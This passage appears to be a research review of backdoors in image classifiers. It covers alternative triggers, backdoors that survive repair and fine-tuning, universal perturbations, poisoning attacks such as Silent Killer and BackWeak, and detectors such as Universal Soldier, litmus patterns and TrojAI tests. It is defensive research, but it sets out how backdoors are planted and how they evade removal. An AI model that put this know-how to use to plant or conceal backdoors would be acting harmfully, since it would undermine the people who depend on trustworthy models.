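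| Backdoor | Optimised change | Rise in probability of the target class | Rank of the target class among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP (corner patch) | Central patch | 3.43 points | 1st |
| BadCLIP (corner patch) | Whole image | 0.11 points | 147th |
| BadVision (whole image) | Central patch | 0.03 points | 218th |
| BadVision (whole image) | Whole image | 30.61 points | 1st |

The rises are relative to a random change of the same type, and the ranks order the classes by how much their probability went up. A patch of the wrong size in the wrong place shifted the model's output towards the planted target, but a change of the wrong kind did not. The patch's effect is a trace of the backdoor that is useful to a defender, but a rise of 3.43 points will rarely change the predicted class, so the patch is much too weak to work as an alternative trigger.

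In *Lilith*, patterns from outside the trained trigger's family also failed to activate the backdoor. *Lilith* reports that poisoning does not always make triggered images form the compact cluster its theory depends on.

### Building triggers from the model alone

Researchers showed in 2020 that an attacker who has neither the planted trigger nor the training data can make alternative triggers, with some human inspection of images. The attacker first uses Denoised Smoothing to build a smoothed version of the classifier, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, denoises each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise hides the fine, nearly invisible changes that ordinary adversarial attacks rely on, so an adversarial example against the smoothed classifier has to use larger shapes and colours that a person can see.

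The attacker looks at several such images, picks out a striking colour or crops a suspicious piece, and uses it as a patch. This produced several effective alternative triggers for high-resolution models from ImageNet and the TrojAI programme, and was more efficient than modelling the whole distribution of triggers. In a user study, participants also used the method to tell easily whether a classifier had a backdoor.

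The user study is a kind of control, since people could not have recognised backdoored classifiers if clean ones gave the same images. But it tests only how the images look. To attribute a patch's ASR to the backdoor, one would also have to compare it with the ASR of patches built from clean classifiers in the same way and at the same size. Clean classifiers have adversarial patches too, although Qiao and colleagues point out that these are often large and brightly coloured, while a backdoor trigger can be a single pixel.

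### Do ordinary adversarial attacks find the backdoor?

If many patterns besides the planted trigger can activate a backdoor, an adversarial attack with no chosen target class should often push images into the backdoor's target class. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. They changed 10,000 CIFAR-10 images just enough to make clean and backdoored models misclassify them, without choosing the wrong class. The clean model's predictions were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, at about 11% each. On models with WaNet's warping backdoor, more than 40% of predictions went to the target class, whichever of the ten classes that was.

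Triggers that blend in a picture or a pattern of stripes gave similar results. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also reports that adversarial attacks on backdoored models tend to push images towards the target class, while attacks on clean models can push them towards any class.

Mu and colleagues also measured the distance in feature space between adversarial images and triggered images. Planting the backdoor reduced this distance from 48.1 to 15.9 for the warp trigger, from 124.2 to 75.1 for the blended trigger and from 40.4 to 28.7 for the input-aware trigger. They conclude that adversarial and triggered images activate the same neurons. But some of the drop is unavoidable, because the backdoored model puts more of the adversarial images in the same class as the triggered ones.

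Mu and colleagues also have a proof for linear classifiers, which compute each class's score as a weighted sum of the pixels. Training on poisoned images builds up the trigger P in the target class's weights, so an attack that looks for the quickest way to raise a wrong class's score will move partly along P. When the classifier gets clean images right by a very large margin, the lower bound on the share of the perturbation's length that lies along P approaches 38%. That is more than chance would give, but it allows an angle of up to about 67 degrees between the perturbation and the trigger.

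Abad, Franch and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment in 2026 and got the opposite result. With a budget of 8/255, the target class was among the least common wrong answers on their backdoored CIFAR-10 models. A ResNet-18 with the warping backdoor assigned only 1.03% of the images to that class. They explain that such an attack pushes an image across the nearest class boundary, which for most images does not lead into the backdoor region.

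The two sets of models differ in ways that could account for this. Mu and colleagues' warping trigger had an ASR of 99.5%, with clean accuracy of about 94%. The model that Abad, Franch and colleagues attacked had an ASR of 60.3% and a clean accuracy of 78.9%, so its backdoor may have been too weak to bias perturbations towards the target class. Mu and colleagues also chose the perturbation settings separately for each backdoor. Karayalçin and colleagues found that in vision transformers the result varied with the trigger and the dataset. So a bias towards the target class can be a sign of a backdoor, but its absence does not show that the model is clean.

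### A search guided by the backdoor direction

Abad, Franch and colleagues make the most ambitious case for alternative triggers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They argue that searching only for changes that produce the target class may miss the backdoor. A change can make the model classify an image of a cat as a dog by adding dog-like features or by activating the backdoor. Their feature-guided attack therefore also rewards changes that affect the model's internal features as the planted trigger does.

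They first estimated the backdoor direction d in the last layer before the classifier head. To check it, they moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along d in small steps. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% at the start to about 90% after 60% of the distance, and was close to 100% at the end.

The search then looks for a change δ to one image that minimises

L(f(x + δ), y_t) − β · A(φ(x + δ) − φ(x), d)

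The first term is the ordinary loss of a targeted adversarial attack. In the second, A measures how well the shift in features lines up with d, and β sets the weight of this term. With β = 0, only the ordinary targeted attack remains. Calculating d requires the planted trigger, so the search is a tool for studying backdoors more than a realistic attack by an outsider.

Abad, Franch and colleagues planted backdoors in ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks pretrained on ImageNet, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They poisoned 5% or 10% of the images with a white 3-by-3 square (BadNets), a faint Hello Kitty picture (Blended), a warp (WaNet) or an input-aware trigger. The table gives the ResNet-18 results with a budget of 32/255. The planted and guided figures are for 10% poisoning. The ASR appears to include images already in the target class.

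| Dataset | Backdoor | Planted trigger | Guided search | Plain targeted search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 84.0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 60.3% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Input-aware | 88.3% | 92.4% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | 94.8% | 96.3% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Blended | 81.2% | 94.2% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | WaNet | 53.9% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
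| CIFAR-100 | Input-aware | 85.6% | 80.0% | 82.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BadNets | 99.6% | 89.5% | 93.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Blended | 88.0% | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WaNet | 86.8% | 96.3% | 96.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Input-aware | 96.4% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

The guided search usually reached the target class, often more reliably than the planted trigger did. But the plain search, which uses no information about the backdoor, did as well or better in all twelve cases, with 20 steps instead of 200. Guidance made the features follow d more closely, and more so as β increased, but it did not make the attack more successful.

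The WaNet rows raise a further doubt. The planted warp worked on only 60.3% of CIFAR-10 images, while the perturbations found by the searches worked on 100%. The perturbations may activate the backdoor much more effectively than the trigger that created it, and Qiao and colleagues saw something similar with patches. But the perturbations could also be exploiting the ordinary weakness of an undefended network.

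The type of backdoor mattered a lot at smaller budgets. With 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the plain search reached 97% to 99% for the first three backdoors and 22.3% for the input-aware one. On CIFAR-100, the input-aware figure was 7.1%. Abad, Franch and colleagues attribute the low input-aware figures to the trigger being different for each image. Nguyen and Tran's original version of the attack also trains the classifier to ignore patterns made for other images, which may make the classifier harder to mislead in general.

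### Alternative triggers on repaired models

In their main experiment, Abad, Franch and colleagues ran the guided search on models that appeared to be repaired. They had applied two repair methods to the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 models. BAN fine-tunes the network on a small set of clean images while perturbing its neurons, and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes it to imitate the internal attention maps of a clean "teacher" network.

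| Backdoor | Planted trigger after BAN | Guided search after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | Guided search after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Chance is about 10% here, so the planted triggers had stopped working almost everywhere, but the guided search still succeeded on most images. Abad, Franch and colleagues take this as evidence that repair breaks the link between one pattern and the target class but leaves the backdoor region intact.

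They also tried unlearning, which fine-tunes the model on triggered images with correct labels. After five passes through data in which 10% of the images carried the planted trigger, that trigger's ASR fell close to chance, except for the input-aware trigger. Perturbations from the guided search often still worked on the resulting models, and new searches also succeeded.

Unlearning the alternative triggers failed even more clearly. After the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 models were fine-tuned on the perturbed images with correct labels, the same kind of perturbation still succeeded on 97.7% of images for BadNets, 99.3% for WaNet and 95.7% for Blended. The researchers conclude that removing one alternative trigger leaves others in the region working. A simpler explanation is that each perturbation is specific to one image, so the models had no shared pattern to unlearn.

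### Would the search succeed without a backdoor?

Abad, Franch and colleagues tested clean models only with the planted triggers, and took the chance-level attack success rate as confirmation that clean models "have no inherent backdoor region". The relevant comparison is to run the targeted search on a clean model with the same budget and number of steps.

Their formal definition makes this gap more serious, because it defines the backdoor region as all of the feature space that the classifier assigns to the target class. By that definition, a clean model also has a backdoor region, which is where it places real images of that class. Entering the region then means being misclassified as the target class, which is what a targeted adversarial attack is designed to cause.

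The alignment with d was supposed to separate the two cases, but it is weak evidence in the layer they chose. The classifier head there gives each class k the score w_k · φ + b_k. To turn a truck into a deer, a shift v in the features has to satisfy

(w_deer − w_truck) · v > m

where m is truck's lead over deer. This holds for the planted trigger's shift and for every successful adversarial shift, so both have to point partly the same way.

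Suppose features have only two coordinates, w_deer − w_truck is (1, 0) and m is 3. A trigger that moves the image by (4, 3) and a perturbation that moves it by (4, −3) both cross the boundary. Their cosine similarity is (16 − 9) / 25 = 0.28, although they share only the class they lead to. In the experiments, Abad, Franch and colleagues describe the plain and guided searches as similarly aligned. They infer that the backdoor region is so large that different searches converge on it. But any route to the target class may look like this in the last layer. At middle layers of vision transformers, perturbations that reached the target class did not follow the route of a BadNets patch.

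The theoretical argument doesn't settle the question either. Because the network reduces 3,072 pixel values to 512 features, at least 2,560 independent directions of small change to an image leave the features almost unchanged, but this is also true of clean networks and so is not specific to backdoored ones. Abad, Franch and colleagues offer a proof that backdoor training inevitably produces alternative triggers, but it assumes robustness, broadly that small changes to an image do not alter the classifier's answer. That assumption implies that near copies of the trigger will work. Whether patterns that look quite different will also work has to be tested by experiment.

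*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) comes closest to making the missing comparison. It generated targeted perturbations of up to 8/255 on four other networks and applied them to a clean classifier and a backdoored one. The clean classifier put between 41% and 76% of the perturbed images in the chosen class, 55% on average, while the backdoored one averaged 90%. Planting the backdoor therefore made the model much easier to mislead. However, this backdoor came from training on perturbations of the same kind, so the result doesn't show that planting a white-square trigger would have the same effect.

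The clean figures matter more for the repaired models. Perturbations made on one network usually lose some strength on another, so a search run directly on a clean classifier should do better than 55%. The 63% to 88% on repaired models is therefore not clearly above what that search would give.

Results for the input-aware backdoor even suggest that repair can restore a network's ordinary weakness to perturbations. The guided search reached 74% and 85% success on the two repaired input-aware models. If those experiments used the search's default budget of 8/255, success rose sharply, since a plain search with that budget had reached only 22% before repair. Fine-tuning that undid the network's unusual resistance to perturbations would explain such a rise, but a surviving backdoor would not. If the budget was 32/255 instead, the rise disappears, but success at such a large budget is weaker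 evidence of any special weakness.

### Which claims survive, and what would test the others

The evidence indicates that a model trained on one small patch often responds to a family of patches, some of them visibly different from the original. Qiao and colleagues' results on the nine untouched classes rule out the obvious alternative explanation. Mu and colleagues' comparison of backdoored models with a clean one is also good evidence that planting a backdoor can redirect ordinary adversarial perturbations towards the target class, though this depends on the model and the trigger. The evidence does not yet show that the perturbations found on repaired models use what is left of the backdoor.

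The easiest test would be to run the same search on the teacher network from the NAD experiment, which is clean and already trained. If the search reached 63% to 85% there, the results on the repaired models would show only that they are as easy to attack as a clean one. If it reached 20%, most of the success on the repaired models would have to come from the backdoor. Fine-tuning can itself change how easily a network is misled, so another clean model should go through the same repair. Running the search for each of the nine other classes in the repaired model would also help, because a surviving backdoor should make the planted target easier to reach than the rest.

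None of this would show that the alternative triggers work through the same internal mechanism as the planted one. To test that, a researcher could remove the backdoor direction from an early or middle layer, as Karayalçin and colleagues did for planted triggers, and see whether the alternative triggers stop working while attacks on other classes succeed as before.

Abad, Franch and colleagues leave the search for a universal alternative trigger, a single pattern that works across many images and models, to future work. Earlier patches come close to this within one model. Each patch generated by Qiao and colleagues is a fixed pattern, tested at random positions on many images. The patches cut from smoothed adversarial images in 2020 are also fixed patterns, and an attacker can make them without knowing the trigger's size.

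Each of these patches works across images, but only on the model that produced it, and those found by Qiao and colleagues have the same format as the planted trigger. The patches were found in models with a working backdoor, so they don't show what happens after repair. A single faint pattern that misled a repaired model on most images, but had no such effect on clean models, would be much stronger evidence of a lasting weakness than thousands of perturbations that each fit one image.

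## What do universal perturbations show about clean and backdoored models?

Researchers first found universal perturbations in clean models. These are single faint patterns that mislead a classifier on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, added one fixed pattern, nearly invisible to people, to thousands of photographs and changed the answers of leading classifiers on most of them. Finding a universal perturbation in a backdoored model therefore proves little unless it works better than the ones in clean models, or in a different way.

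### Definition and search

Let k(x) be the class that a classifier assigns to an image x. A vector v is a universal perturbation if it meets two conditions:

‖v‖_p ≤ ξ

P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition limits the size of v to the perturbation budget ξ. With p = ∞, the size is the largest change to any one colour value. With p = 2, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The second condition requires v to change the predicted class of at least a share 1 − δ of images. The share it changes is called its fooling rate. This is a looser measure than ASR because it counts a change to any other class.

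In the targeted form, the second condition becomes P(k(x + v) = t) ≥ 1 − δ, where t is a class chosen in advance. A faint trigger that adds the same pattern to every image meets this condition in a backdoored model. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, add that for a trigger to be genuine, a clean model should rarely output the target class when the trigger is present.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build v from a small collection of images:

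1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image x. If adding v already changes its predicted class, skip it.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change Δv that pushes x + v across the nearest class boundary.
4. Add Δv to v. If the result exceeds the budget, replace it with the closest vector that doesn't.
5. Go through the collection again until v changes the answer for a share 1 − δ of the images.

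In step 4, suppose p = 2, the budget is 2,000, and v has become (1500, 2000), which has length 2,500. The algorithm multiplies v by 0.8 to get (1200, 1600). Shrinking v can undo its effect on earlier images, so the algorithm usually needs several passes. For a targeted perturbation, step 3 looks for the smallest change that takes x + v into class t.

The universal perturbation depends on the order of the images. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, five random orders gave five perturbations with similar textures, but no two had a cosine similarity above 0.1. A clean network can therefore have many different universal perturbations, just as a backdoored network can have many alternative triggers.

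### Fooling rates in clean networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 training images to compute perturbations for six ImageNet networks, changing no colour value by more than 10 steps out of 255. They measured fooling rates on 50,000 other photographs and tried each perturbation on the other five networks.

| Network used to make the perturbation | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rates on the other five |
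|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |

These were ordinary networks of the time, so the rates don't describe models trained to resist adversarial examples. Transfer between networks was substantial, though at rates well below those on the original network. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) found cases in which a perturbation made for one network worked better on a second network than the one made for that second network.

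Finding a universal perturbation takes few images. With 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, a perturbation changed GoogLeNet's classification of more than 30% of new images. The 2017 work on singular vectors, the directions that a network's layers stretch most, reached 56% with 16 images. *Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017) used no training images. If an attacker can compute the pattern from the network alone, the weakness is a property of the network rather than of the images used in the search. But networks with different designs share part of this weakness, so much of it probably comes from their shared training data.

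GoogLeNet assigned most of the perturbed images to a few "dominant" classes, although the search for the perturbation had no target class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these classes take up large parts of the space of possible images. So even a clean model can have a few classes that attract images from many others, as a backdoor's target class does.

### Why one vector works on so many images

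Universal perturbations can fool a classifier at a much smaller size than random ones, which they could not do if each image needed its own direction of change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that a random perturbation would need a length of about 20,000 to fool a typical ImageNet image, while their universal perturbations had a length of 2,000. On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation of this length fooled 85% of images, and a random one of the same length fooled 10%.

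To explain the difference, they found the shortest change r(x) that moves each image x across a class boundary. This change is perpendicular to the boundary, so it shows which way the boundary faces near x. They scaled the changes for many images to length 1, made them the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values. The faster these values fall, the more the changes concentrate along a few shared directions. They fell quickly for CaffeNet but slowly for random vectors, so most of the boundaries near natural images face in a limited set of directions.

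A linear classifier with two classes is the extreme case, because it has one flat boundary and a single direction moves every image of class A towards class B. The same step moves images already in B further from the boundary, which may also help explain why dominant classes appear.

The researchers tested their explanation by drawing a random vector of length 2,000 from the space spanned by the 100 strongest directions. It fooled 38% of images that were not used to find those directions, nearly four times as many as an unrestricted random vector. The algorithm reaches 85% because it chooses the best direction within that space.

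### Triggers that work without a backdoor

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, calls a universal adversarial patch a "ghost" backdoor because it acts like a trigger but exists in clean models too. According to the review, an attacker can choose any trigger, whereas a universal patch depends on the model, and triggers usually succeed more often, especially with a chosen target class. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) adds that triggers can be much smaller than universal patches.

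These differences disappear when an attacker uses a universal perturbation as the trigger. *Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023) computed a targeted universal perturbation on a clean network, then altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, without changing their labels, so that a new network would learn to rely on it. The perturbation then made the new network classify 90.7% of images from one chosen class as another, averaged over 24 class pairs on ResNet-18. The attack's success depended heavily on how well the search for the perturbation had gone.

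The rationale for such attacks, given in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023), is that it is easier to strengthen a flaw the model already has than to implant a new one. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) describes its method as a backdoor attack in the title, but the method doesn't change the model. It applies a fixed change to the input of a deployed model and exploits biases the model already has.

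In such cases a high ASR doesn't show how much planting the backdoor contributed. Wang and Zhao measured this by applying published triggers to clean models. They studied attacks on knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The attacker publishes a backdoored teacher and hopes that students trained on clean images will inherit the backdoor. The table compares ADBA, an earlier attack that they reimplemented, with their own, BackWeak, on ResNet-34 teachers. ImageNet-50 is a set of 50 ImageNet classes, and the ASR excludes images of the target class.

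| Trigger and dataset | ASR on a clean teacher | ASR after planting | Clean accuracy before and after planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 97.6% | 90.6%, 73.8% |
| ADBA, ImageNet-50 | 1.2% | 90.1% | 74.1%, 27.3% |
| BackWeak, CIFAR-10 | 4.9% | 99.97% | 90.6%, 88.0% |
| BackWeak, ImageNet-50 | 5.8% | 99.9% | 74.1%, 71.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the ADBA trigger was already a strong universal perturbation before it was planted, and planting it raised the ASR by only about three points. The trigger also reached an ASR of over 95% on three clean student networks. On ImageNet-50, it did almost nothing to clean models, but the 90.1% ASR after planting is also misleading, because the backdoored teacher classified only 27.3% of clean images correctly and the trigger raised the average probability of the target class by just 17.6 percentage points. The teacher must therefore have given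 the target class a high probability even without the trigger.

BackWeak's triggers show the opposite pattern. An optimiser pushes the trigger towards the target class but pauses whenever the model assigns more than 5% of images to that class, and further training with a very low learning rate then plants the backdoor. A plain white 5-by-5 patch raised the target class's probability by 0.6 points on a clean model and had an ASR of 98.5% after planting, so the response to it came almost entirely from the planting.

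Wang and Zhao also examined SCAR, an attack reported to leave the backdoor dormant in the teacher and active in the student. In their simplified version, they optimised a universal perturbation against clean networks and then trained the teacher to ignore it. Students that learned from this teacher on clean images did not learn to ignore the perturbation. With a budget of 32/255, it succeeded on 1.5% of images in the teacher and 84% to 88% in the students. With 8/255, it had little effect even on a clean teacher and succeeded on less than 5% of images in the students. The apparent backdoor in the students was the ordinary weakness of an undefended network. This result applies to the simplified attack, and the original SCAR procedure might plant something beyond this weakness.

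### What a lasting backdoor region would predict

If planting a backdoor creates a lasting region in feature space that many patterns can reach, searches for universal perturbations should find it. This hypothesis leads to three testable predictions.

| Prediction | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Reaching the target class takes a smaller universal change than reaching other classes, or the same class in a clean model | The sizes are similar across classes, or in clean and backdoored models |
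| Searches from different random starts keep arriving at the target class | They end in different classes, or favour one class just as strongly in clean models |
| The target class stays easier to reach after a defender disables the planted trigger | It becomes as hard to reach as in a clean model that went through the same repair |

The first two predictions could both hold even if the backdoor is only an association with one pattern, because a good search can rediscover that pattern and the target class will still need the smallest change. To show that the backdoor is more than that, the patterns found by the search would also have to differ from the planted trigger in more than detail, or keep working after the trigger has stopped working.

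A region should also have some depth. Abad, Franch and colleagues assume that most small changes to a triggered image leave it in the target class, because a trigger must survive image compression and resizing to work in practice. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) uses a similar idea to detect triggered images. Its detector computes a universal perturbation on the suspect model from 300 clean images and adds it to each incoming image. This should change the class of a clean image but leave a triggered image in the target class.

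That test can mislead in two ways. A universal perturbation with a fooling rate of 80% leaves the predicted class of one clean image in five unchanged, and the detector would treat those images as triggered. If the perturbation pushes images towards the target class, triggered images will stay in that class however shallow the region is.

### Searching for the target class

In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) tested whether universal perturbations are smaller for backdoored models than for clean ones. They expected this because a perturbation could follow the backdoor's shortcut to the target class.

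For each class, their method first runs the targeted search on 300 images, or 500 for ImageNet, until it misleads about 60% of them. It then starts trigger inversion from the result, using a mask and a pattern as in Neural Cleanse, and adds a term that keeps the changed image similar to the original. The method flags a class as backdoored if its final pattern is unusually small. In one ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor, the pattern for the target class had a size of 4.5, while the patterns for the other nine classes averaged 53.8.

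The main experiments covered 240 models. The table counts how many of them each method flagged as backdoored.

| Models | Number | Flagged by Universal Soldier | Flagged by Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, CIFAR-10 | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Small patches, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 98 | 93 |
| Larger patches, ten ImageNet classes | 45 | 44 | 44 |
| Latent Backdoor (a 4-by-4 patch), CIFAR-10 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
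| Input-aware triggers, CIFAR-10 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The last row accounts for much of the difference. Neural Cleanse starts from a random pattern, and Xu and colleagues observed that its search hardly changed that pattern. It therefore rarely found the subtle features an input-aware trigger uses. Starting from a universal perturbation gave the search a pattern the network already responded to. However, the patterns recovered from the input-aware models had an average size of only 0.13, a small fraction of one pixel. It is doubtful that these were working triggers, even though the method identified the correct class in all 15 models.

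Results were weaker on German traffic signs, where the method flagged 3 of 15 clean models and missed 5 of 30 backdoored ones. With 43 sign classes, 300 images give fewer than ten per class. Xu and colleagues also note that with more classes, some will have strong features of their own, and a pattern about the size of a trigger can imitate those features.

Without a penalty on the size of the pattern, a search on a small digit classifier produced features of the corresponding digit for each clean class and features of the trigger for the backdoored class. A universal search can therefore find a pattern for any class, and the target class differs in how little change it requires.

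This supports the prediction about size for small-patch backdoors. It doesn't show that patterns other than the planted trigger activate the backdoor, because many of the recovered patterns may be the planted patch. The sizes also come from the second stage, which searches for small visible patterns, so they don't measure how easily a faint perturbation of the whole image can move it into the target class.

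### Test patterns that work across models

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that can be added to many images. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, looked for a few patterns that work across many models. Each is a complete artificial image rather than an addition to a photograph. The defender feeds these images into a suspect model, and a small classifier uses the resulting scores to predict whether the model has a backdoor.

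The patterns z₁, …, z_M and the classifier h learn together from models known to be clean or backdoored. Training minimises

Σ_n L(h(f_n(z₁), …, f_n(z_M)), c_n) + λ Σ_m R(z_m)

where f_n(z) is the list of class scores that model n gives to pattern z, c_n records whether that model has a backdoor, and R penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

For most datasets, Kolouri and colleagues trained about 2,000 models, half of them with backdoors. Each backdoor made the model classify images of one class as one other class when they carried a small patch. The researchers drew 20 patches by hand and used ten to train the detector and the other ten to test it. The table gives the AUC with ten litmus patterns, with ten images of random noise in their place, and with a version of Neural Cleanse that is given the trigger's size.

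| Models | Litmus patterns | Random noise | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, VGG-like | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Traffic signs, VGG-like | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-like | 0.96 | 0.58 | not run |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-like | 0.92 | 0.54 | not run |

A few fixed images can therefore expose backdoors with different patches, because these backdoors leave similar enough traces in the models' responses. Kolouri and colleagues propose that each litmus pattern becomes a collage of many possible triggers, so a backdoored model is likely to react to some part of it. That would fit the finding that planting one patch makes a model respond to a family of patches.

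Kolouri and colleagues tested litmus patterns under conditions that favoured detection. By default, they trained with one poisoned image for every two clean ones, far more than the 1% or 5% usual elsewhere. They varied this ratio only on digits, where the method still scored above 95% at one in a hundred, while the noise baseline fell to almost 60%. The triggers all came from one hand-drawn set of small patches, and a detector trained on 7-by-7 patches reached an AUC of only 0.83 on models with 5-by-5 ones. An attacker who knew the patterns and the classifier could also train a backdoored model to pass the test. Litmus patterns can only be used to detect that a model differs from clean ones, so they don't show that any pattern other than the planted trigger would work in an attack.

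### Optimised patches in the TrojAI programme

The TrojAI test team ran the most direct comparison between clean and backdoored models. Reese and colleagues describe tests on Round 11 of the programme, in which the models classified traffic signs placed on background scenes. Some backdoors responded to a small polygon on the sign, and others to a colour filter over the image. All the models had some adversarial training, but this protected them mainly against faint changes to the whole image, so the team searched for patches, which are universal perturbations confined to a small area.

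For each search, the team picked one class of sign at random and optimised a patch to make the model misread signs of that class, always as the same other sign if possible. They didn't choose which other sign. The search used the same image processing as the original training data, apart from steps such as added rain and fog that an optimiser can't handle. They ran it from five random starts for each model and each of six kinds of patch:

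| Position | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right corner, in an image of 256 by 256 pixels | 48 pixels wide | 32 pixels wide | 16 pixels wide |
| On the sign, as a share of the sign's area | 50% to 75% | 35% to 50% | 5% to 15% |

Patches had similar success on clean and backdoored models, and on average did slightly worse on the backdoored ones. Large corner patches worked consistently well on both groups, apparently because the model treated the patch as the main sign. The median success of small corner patches was typically below 20%. Small patches on the sign, which imitate the polygon triggers, did better.

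Clean and backdoored models differed only in their highest attack success rates. With small patches on the sign, some searches on backdoored models had a success rate above 80%, while none on clean models did. Many of these patches reproduced the planted behaviour. When the chosen class of sign had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches sent it to the same wrong class as the trigger did. When it had none, 18% still sent it to the target class of some trigger in the model.

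The 73% figure is far above chance. The models had at least 28 classes, so if all wrong classes were equally likely, a search would find a given one less than 4% of the time. Most of the recovered patches also looked like the planted polygons. In one case, a patch on the sign produced the effect of a planted colour filter, although it looked nothing like the filter. That patch seems to be an alternative trigger, but it is only one example.

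When the team removed every patch that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, clean and backdoored models gave similar results for all six kinds of patch. No small patch on the sign then had an ASR above 80%, while the planted triggers almost always worked. This suggests that planting a backdoor adds one strong weakness to a model and leaves its other weaknesses largely unchanged.

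The team also tested whether any patch would work by replacing the optimised content with black, random noise or a sign that was not in the training data. In the corner of the image, black and noise patches had no effect at any size. On the sign itself, black patches sometimes worked, probably because they hid part of it, but the optimised patches always did better. Clean models are therefore vulnerable to specific patterns, which a search has to find.

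### Clean models that detectors misjudged

Natural weaknesses might explain why detectors sometimes flag clean models. To look for evidence of this, Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector and identified the clean models that at least half of these detectors flagged. These made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models in most rounds, but only 1 of 108 in Round 11.

An optimiser could find effective patches in the Round 11 clean models, but detectors almost never mistook those models for backdoored ones. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses didn't distort the programme's scores. That is reasonable for Round 11, but a round with only one misjudged model can't show whether such weaknesses cause false alarms elsewhere.

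For the other rounds, the team compared the settings of the misjudged models with those of 10,000 random, equally large groups of clean models. In Round 4, with image classifiers, the misjudged models stood out only in that they tended to have been trained against larger adversarial perturbations. The misjudged models in Round 5, which classified the sentiment of product reviews, also tended to have been trained against larger perturbations, and half of the 36 had been trained on the same one of 11 datasets.

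Checking many settings against a 95% threshold will sometimes flag one by chance, so a result that repeats in a second round is stronger evidence than either round alone. The detectors correctly classified many other clean models with the same settings. The team didn't run patch searches on the misclassified models, so it is unknown whether those models had more natural weaknesses.

### How far universality counts as evidence

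If a single pattern makes a model misclassify most images, the weakness is in the model rather than in any particular image, but the pattern doesn't show how the weakness arose.

Testing a pattern on other networks can help to separate natural universal perturbations from backdoor triggers. Natural perturbations partly transfer to other networks trained on the same data, while a pattern that depends on a backdoor should lose its effect on a clean network. BackWeak's white patch does lose its effect, but the ADBA trigger on CIFAR-10 does not. A pattern can also combine both sources, as in Silent Killer, where poisoning strengthens a weakness that was already present. In that case, the useful measure is how much the pattern's ASR changes after the backdoor is planted.

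A network that never had a backdoor can also remain vulnerable to new universal perturbations after training on known ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for the clean VGG-F network and trained it for five more passes through the data, adding one of the ten to about half of the images while keeping the correct labels. A newly computed perturbation then fooled the network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. After they repeated the whole procedure, the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds brought no improvement.

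## Is a planted trigger different from a feature the model learned by itself?

Universal perturbations can mislead clean models, but most are faint. Backdoor triggers can also be visible patches, colour filters or warps. A natural backdoor is a pattern that works like such a trigger on a model nobody tampered with. If natural backdoors are common and behave like planted ones, a trigger's success is only weak evidence that someone attacked the model.

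### Natural backdoors in downloaded models

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for natural backdoors in 56 models from public sources: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two models that analyse computer code. By their definition, which doesn't mention tampering, a model has a backdoor if it is accurate on ordinary inputs and a single transformation makes it output a chosen class for most inputs, while a person would still recognise the original content.

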